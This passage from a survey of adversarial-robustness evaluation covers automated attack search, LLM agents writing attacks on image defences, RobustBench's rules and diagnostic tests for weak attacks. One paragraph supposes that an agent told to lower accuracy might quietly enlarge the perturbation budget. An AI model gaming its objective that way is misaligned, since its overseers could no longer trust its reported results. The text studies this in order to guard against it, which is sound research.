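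These results weaken the 2020 claim, because a program doesn't need one strategy for every defence if it can test many and choose. But people had discovered all the techniques in the lists, some of them while breaking these same defences. Yao and colleagues call their search space "inherently incomplete" and expect experts to keep inventing new kinds of attack.

DUCAT, the later defence with dummy classes, helps show where that limit lies. Most of the program's losses would wrongly count "dummy cat" as a success. Matching the logits of a normal picture of a dog might still work, because that picture should have low logits for both "cat" and "dummy cat". If so, the search could break a defence that nobody had thought of when the program was written, but only because its list happened to include a suitable loss.

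### Choosing attacks by their gain per step

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated a smaller part of the job. Their method, AutoAE, decides which known attacks to combine and how many steps to give each. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack a and step count t with the highest

(Q(with a run for t steps) − Q(without it)) / t,

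where Q is the share of images that at least one attack in the set breaks.

At each step of building its ensemble, AutoAE adds the attack that breaks the most remaining images per attack step. Suppose attack A breaks 30 of 100 images in 50 steps and attack B breaks 40 in 100 steps. AutoAE adds A first because it breaks 0.6 images per step, compared with 0.4 for B. If B would then break 15 of the remaining images in 100 steps (0.15 per step) and attack C would break 8 in 32 steps (0.25 per step), AutoAE adds C next. It stops when no attack would break more images or when the total would pass 1,000 steps.

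Each addition helps less as the set grows, because more of the images it could break are already broken. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and number of steps. This guarantee is loose for measuring robustness, because AutoAE could meet it by breaking only 38% of images when the best combination would break 60%. The guarantee also applies only to the network and images used to build the set.

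AutoAE searches a much narrower space than Yao and colleagues did. The space contains 11 versions of existing attacks, five for ℓ∞ budgets and six for ℓ2, each with eight possible step counts and no restarts. AutoAE can't alter the network, use BPDA or change a loss.

Liu and colleagues built one set of attacks for each distance on older CIFAR-10 networks, ranked 49th and 14th on RobustBench, and ran both sets unchanged on 45 leading defences. The attacks matched or beat the existing attack ensembles on all but one defence, where they fell short by 0.02 points. They also reduced accuracy below the lowest previously recorded figure on 29 defences.

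Only two of these 29 improvements exceeded one percentage point, and the largest lowered an ℓ2 score from 67.68% to 64.40%. On the 20 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, no improvement was larger than 0.46 points. AutoAE is a slightly better fixed test for ordinary adversarially trained networks. All 45 defences were deterministic, and the results don't show that a program can adapt to an unusual defence.

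Liu and colleagues also built a set of attacks specifically for the top-ranked ℓ∞ network, and report that it lowered accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for their general set. Such a large drop is hard to believe without confirmation, because the specialised set consists of four standard attacks with a few hundred steps at most, and RobustBench's lowest figure for the network is 66.56%. Testing the saved adversarial images on the original network could settle the matter.

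### Language models that write the attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how researchers usually broke image defences by writing code by hand and then running it. Search programs automate much of the trial and error that follows once the code is written. A language model might also be able to write the code, including techniques that are not on any prepared list.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with language-model agents, which can read files, run code and use the results to decide what to do next. Two of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the 2020 study. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course that rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse.

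An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions within a fixed budget (8/255 on CIFAR-10). It succeeds if accuracy on those images is less than half of clean accuracy. Simply asking a model to write an attack never worked, even with eight attempts per defence, so Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages:

1. Run the defence on an image and get its class probabilities (the forward pass).
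2. Make the whole procedure differentiable.
3. Use the gradient for a one-step FGSM attack.
4. Extend FGSM to an iterative attack such as PGD.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code, broke 11 of the 51 research defences and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but fewer research defences (the March 2025 preprint reports six in one place and nine in another). Someone who tested the models only on the exercises would have chosen the one that did worse on research code.

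### Where the agents got stuck

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the forward pass for 31 of the 51 research defences, a differentiable version for 22, FGSM for 13 and PGD for 11. Of its 40 failures, 20 came at the forward pass, before it had a working copy of the defence to attack.

Many defences processed images with ordinary Python code that was hard to convert into operations on arrays of numbers. For some defences that used randomness, the agent made a correct copy but failed to identify it as correct because the outputs varied slightly each time. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

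The later failures were closer to those of human evaluators. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless. When a defence masked its gradients and PGD made no progress, the agent never found the right fix.

The next table compares the best score from any agent with results from other studies. The networks may differ, so small gaps mean little.

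| Defence | Clean accuracy | Best agent | Lowest score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Self-supervised purification | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Score-based purification (ADP) | 85.3% | No reduction | 33.5% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | About 11% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | 94.0% | No working attack | 0% |

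The agents nearly matched experts on the first two defences but barely affected the ensemble defence. Their failure on Max-Mahalanobis probably came more from the code than from the attack, since AutoAttack reduces that defence's robust accuracy to 0% without any adaptation.

To count as a success against TRADES, an attack would have to bring the network's accuracy below 42.7%, more than ten points lower than AutoAttack does. If AutoAttack's estimate is roughly right, no correct attack can do this. The benchmark includes several such adversarially trained networks, so even a perfect agent would probably score less than 51 out of 51. Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting the average accuracy across all defences, which gives an agent credit for smaller reductions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attacks brought this average down to 63.5%, from 85.8% on unaltered images.

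The agents might have benefited from reading about published attacks on some of these defences. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because success rates hardly changed when they gave an agent the relevant attack paper. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

### What about newer agents?

The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published later in 2025 adds results for Claude Opus 4, which broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the exercises. The strongest group of agents together broke 37% of the defences and 87% of the exercises. No results for later models appear to have been published, and *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's collection of agent logs, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models of late 2026 are far better at writing and debugging code, so agents could probably now break well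 over 37% of the research defences.

Attacks on language models offer some indirect evidence. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents devised attack algorithms that beat existing ones, mostly by recombining known methods.

*AttackPilot* (2025) reports a more direct but puzzling result on images. An agent tuned the settings of a working PGD script it had been given, which lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 45.0% to 7.1%. The agent then failed to turn the script into Carlini and Wagner's attack and introduced many bugs. Better settings rarely lower the accuracy of a properly adversarially trained network by more than a few points, so the 38-point drop suggests that this network was unusually weak or that the agent had increased the perturbation budget. An agent told only to lower accuracy has an incentive to change the budget if it can, so a separate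 program should check the finished images against the originals, as Zhang and colleagues did.

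## What should a robustness benchmark require?

Anyone who attacks a defence, by hand or with a program, needs a precise claim to test and a working copy of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) gives a checklist for evaluating defences, based on published evaluations that had failed in ways its advice would have revealed. The checklist starts with flaws that can invalidate a result completely, such as a vague threat model or the lack of an adaptive attack. It then covers mistakes that affect many defences, such as stopping an attack too early, and finally checks for special cases, such as trying 10,000 or more random changes per image.

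Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. They expect some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they note that Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the strongest at the time, did not satisfy them all. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) says that researchers mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply, and cites the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. A benchmark can help by requiring submissions to follow some of the advice.

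### A claim that someone can refute

A benchmark should specify the distance metric, the maximum perturbation size and what the attacker knows. For a randomised defence, it should also specify how many attempts the attacker gets. If a paper says only that its network resists "small changes", the network's designers can dismiss any successful attack as too large.

Carlini and colleagues also require that any secret the defender keeps be impossible to extract by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to the network's outputs fails this test, because an attacker who knows the original outputs can subtract them to recover the vector. Their guidelines reject testing only against an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors, and later regretted not discouraging others from citing it as a precedent.

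Real attackers won't stay within a fixed limit, so it makes sense to add other threat models and score each one separately. RobustBench, for example, has separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common image corruptions.

### Code and weights that still run

According to the guidelines, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences for their 2018 study as evaluating them. Rebuilding also introduces errors, as it did with stochastic activation pruning.

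Released code is often hard to run. Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers from ten years to build *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of language-model agents, and found 1,652 that might describe defences. They then selected 211 that definitely did, had public code and differed from one another. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defences from only 46 of the 211 papers, or 22%. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code and training the network.

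Carlini and colleagues stress that they aren't calling the other papers wrong, since in many cases they couldn't recreate the right software environment. They also left out most variants of adversarial training to keep the collection diverse, so 22% isn't an estimate for all defence papers with code. But most reviewers won't spend a few hours installing a defence, so few people will ever check results like these.

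A benchmark should require the code and the exact weights that produced the published score, because retraining can produce a different network. The 2019 guidelines also recommend a one-line command that runs the complete defence on an image. Library versions matter too. *RobustBench* reports that different versions changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, which led the benchmark's maintainers to use fixed versions.

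All this takes upkeep, and some companies won't publish their weights. RobustBench lets designers share weights privately with the maintainers, who can then check the score, although outside attackers can't.

### Attacks that have converged

An attack that stops too early makes a defence look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps, trying several step sizes and starting from at least ten random points. For a randomised defence, they suggest first holding the random numbers constant. If the attack still fails, the cause isn't randomness but probably a fault in the attack. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness.

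These checks multiply the computation needed. *RobustBench* reports that even one run of AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10 took 11.8 hours on a single GPU. Repeating the attack with four random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of only 0.016 points, so the attack's randomness hardly affected the score for that network.

A converged attack may still maximise the wrong quantity, as AutoAttack does against DUCAT's dummy classes. The guidelines therefore call for attacks that work in different ways, including one without gradients, one that uses only the final label and one transferred from a similar undefended network. The benchmark should count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

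Averaging accuracy over attacks instead would let weak attacks raise a defence's score. Suppose two attacks leave 40% and 80% accuracy, for an average of 60%. Adding a third that leaves 90% raises the average to 70%, although the defence hasn't changed. Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging in this way.

### An attack by someone else

The thirteen defences from 2020 showed that designers can miss weaknesses in their own work even when they look for them. Benchmark organisers should therefore seek an adaptive attack from someone with no stake in the defence.

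It is difficult to find outside researchers to re-evaluate defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated defences for every ten that proposed them. *AutoAdvExBench* notes that breaking a single defence rarely counts as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to cover eight or more at once. RobustML, an earlier website, relied entirely on outside evaluations and didn't receive enough of them.

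A leaderboard would be nearly empty if every entry had to wait for a volunteer to attack the model. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack on each submitted model itself and adds outside results when they arrive. Entries would be more informative if they also showed whether anyone had tried an adaptive attack, even one that failed. Outside attackers make mistakes too, so they should release their code and final adversarial images.

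### A fair baseline

Thermometer encoding and ME-Net, which their designers combined with adversarial training, both did worse than adversarial training alone. A benchmark should therefore require each defense to be compared with an adversarially trained network that has the same architecture and training data, under equally strong attacks.

Training the second network takes computation and has to be repeated for each dataset. Designers may also object that their method has other benefits, such as faster training or higher clean accuracy. Those benefits can justify a defence, but they need to be measured separately. Bunzel points out that RobustBench lacks undefended networks for comparison, so readers can't see how much each defence reduces clean accuracy.

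Comparisons with earlier defences also need current scores. If a defence claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say new papers should cite 80%.

### Which models RobustBench admits

A new entry needs a public paper and shared weights. Designers who run AutoAttack themselves can list a model temporarily without sharing its weights, but the maintainers mark the score as unverified and may remove it later.

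*RobustBench* sets three further restrictions on the models:

- **Gradients.** The network's gradients must not be zero in general. Rounding the input, for example, leaves only attacks without gradients, which are usually weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardise.
- **Randomness.** The same image must always get the same answer. Otherwise, averaging gradients may not be enough for a strong attack, and even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
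- **Optimisation at test time.** The network can't solve an optimisation problem for each image, because computing gradients through it is very difficult or expensive. Attackers usually need losses designed by hand for such defences.

The maintainers acknowledge that these rules could discourage research on the excluded defences, but they prefer a reliable ranking to one that admits every defence. They promise to relax the rules if someone develops a standard test for the excluded defences. Results on diffusion purifiers support this preference, since DiffPure's score depended heavily on which gradient and attack the evaluator chose.

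*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness can help an attacker who tries repeatedly, and that defences often stay just as robust without it. It recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible. But randomised smoothing needs noise for its certificates, so a complete ban would exclude a method whose guarantees no attack can refute.

The restrictions don't catch every difficult defence, since RobustBench admitted MeanSparse even though its gradient is zero over part of its range.

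### Doubtful scores and corrections

RobustBench flags a score as potentially unreliable if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The idea came from the k-Winners-Take-All defense, where Square Attack succeeded on many images that the gradient attacks had missed.

The flag is raised only if Square Attack finds an adversarial example that the gradient attacks missed. DUCAT would probably not trigger it, because all four attacks would target the harmless dummy class. Pintor and colleagues add that searching without gradients takes a lot of computation, so Square Attack may miss the same images as the other attacks.

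When an outside attack does better than AutoAttack, RobustBench shows the lower score in a separate column. MeanSparse lost its apparent record this way, but papers that have already copied the old score remain uncorrected. A benchmark could reduce this problem by dating every score and keeping the old ones visible next to their replacements.

### RobustBench in 2026

In July 2026, Bunzel described RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. As of June 2026, its instructions still invite better attacks and adaptive evaluations. It also accepts networks with proven robustness. But its newest CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 date from 2024, and it has no SVHN leaderboard.

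Some of the software is also ageing. As of May 2026, RobustBench's maintainers recommend the development version on the package page because automatic model downloads may fail in the stable one. Storage and computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle to upkeep. In 2021, the models took up 24 GB on a $2-a-month storage plan, and the maintainers ran evaluations on their research groups' machines. Checking submissions and repairing old code take people's time, which is harder to fund.

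### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check whether an attack is strong enough by running it on a modified network that they know to be vulnerable. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Choose random points around the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and at least one exactly at its limit.
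2. Run all of them through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the image and the inner points in one class and the points at the limit in another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. At least one adversarial example exists, so a competent attack should find one.
5. Give random guessing about as many tries, to check that the task isn't too easy.

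Zimmermann and colleagues' test requires the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They applied it to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, so the test mostly confirmed known problems.

The other two defences are better evidence that the test is useful, because nobody had broken them before. For the first, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code let the network's internal averages change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these averages and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both parts reduced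 its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Detectors need an additional test, because an attack that ignores the detector might find an acceptable image by luck. Zimmermann and colleagues reverse the detector's decision, so the attack must find an image the detector would normally reject. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions of the test.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test did not reveal this error because the modified network makes no mistakes before the attack. In the other, which evaluated feature scattering, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be informative.

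An evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted examples. On one defence, this made two weak attacks fail more often, while a stronger one still succeeded every time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random guessing then succeeds about as often, the result is not evidence that the attack is strong.

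A defence can also depend on the part of the network that the test replaces. A plain new last layer would remove DUCAT's dummy classes, so AutoAttack could pass the test even though it fails against the real defence. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to rebuild the dummy classes in the modified network. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that an attack is good enough. Nor does an attack's failure prove that the defence is robust, since four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken their defences.

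### Looking for faults during the attack

Pintor and colleagues take a different approach and monitor the attack as it runs. They define six indicators, each with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 very close random points | Average over many random draws |
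| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving noticeably at the end | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss |

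To detect incomplete optimisation, Pintor and colleagues compare how much an attack's best loss falls in the last ten steps with how much it falls over the whole attack. If it falls from 5 to 1 overall, and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 0.2/4, or 5%, of the improvement. The indicator's threshold is 1%, so this attack needs more steps.

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming error, in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for generating adversarial examples. Anyone who used that code without checking the intermediate images could have overestimated a defence's robustness.

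At least one indicator fired on each of seven flawed evaluations, and none fired on two sound ones, which tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Repairing the flawed evaluations reduced accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 48% to 0% for ensemble diversity, and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All, using 100 images each. Two indicators still fired on k-Winners-Take-All after the repairs. These warnings were correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

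The unconstrained-failure indicator also flagged six other defences that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion is too strong for the network from Carmon and colleagues, whose AutoAttack score hardly changed under Yao and colleagues' automated search. An attack can evidently get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255. The warning was justified for another of the six, a detector from Stutz and colleagues, because the same search showed that its AutoAttack score was far too high.

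Pintor and colleagues chose the seven evaluations for their known flaws, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for new defences. They also caution that a better attack may exist even when no indicator fires. The indicators are still worth running because most reuse information from the attack and add little computation.

### Is evaluation getting harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field is moving to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They are writing about language models, where an attacker may want harmful text instead of a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, an evaluator can count errors automatically, limit each pixel change to 8/255 and use gradients to search for attacks. Harmful text has no formal definition, and the attacker can write almost anything.

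Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge can be wrong. If a defence filters answers with a similar model, it may score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing views that researchers may finally be tackling realistic threats, and that blocking a harmful answer in every context might be easier than classifying every image correctly. They reply that a model can express the same harmful information in many ways, which makes it hard to show that it never will.

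Their paper makes an argument without running an experiment, and all four authors have also worked on breaking image defences. But the history of CIFAR-10 supports their concern, because evaluations on it have often failed despite a clear goal and a fixed perturbation budget. They recommend that each paper state whether it studies a practical security problem or a precisely defined scientific one. This would also help readers of image benchmarks, who might otherwise take a score at 8/255 as a measure of practical security.

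### A reporting template

The following example uses an imaginary defence, FilterNet, and invented numbers. FilterNet rounds an image's colour values before passing the image to an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. The baseline is the same network, trained the same way on the same images, without the rounding.

| Item | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Scientific comparison | Scientific comparison |
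| Threat model | ℓ∞, 8/255, white-box, any wrong label | ℓ∞, 8/255, white-box, any wrong label |
| Test images | 10,000 | 26,032 |
| Extra or synthetic training images | None | None |
| Clean accuracy (baseline) | 85.9% (86.3%) | 92.8% (93.1%) |
| AutoAttack | 61.4%, flagged | 63.8%, flagged |
| Designers' adaptive attack, 200 steps | 52.1% | 54.9% |
| Same attack, 400 steps | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| Same attack, 800 steps | Not needed | 53.0% |
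| Planted examples found (random guessing) | 99% (12%) | 98% (15%) |
| Outside adaptive attack | 51.4% | None yet |
| **Worst result per image** | **51.0%** | **52.7%** |
| Baseline, worst result per image | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| Gain over baseline | −0.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Code, weights and adversarial images | Public, with library versions | Public, with library versions |
| Correction | Replaces 61.4% in version 1 | Replaces 63.8% in version 1 |

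If FilterNet's designers had stopped testing after AutoAttack, they would have claimed a gain of about 10 points on each dataset. On SVHN, even their adaptive attack would have suggested a gain of 1.4 points if they had stopped it after 200 steps.
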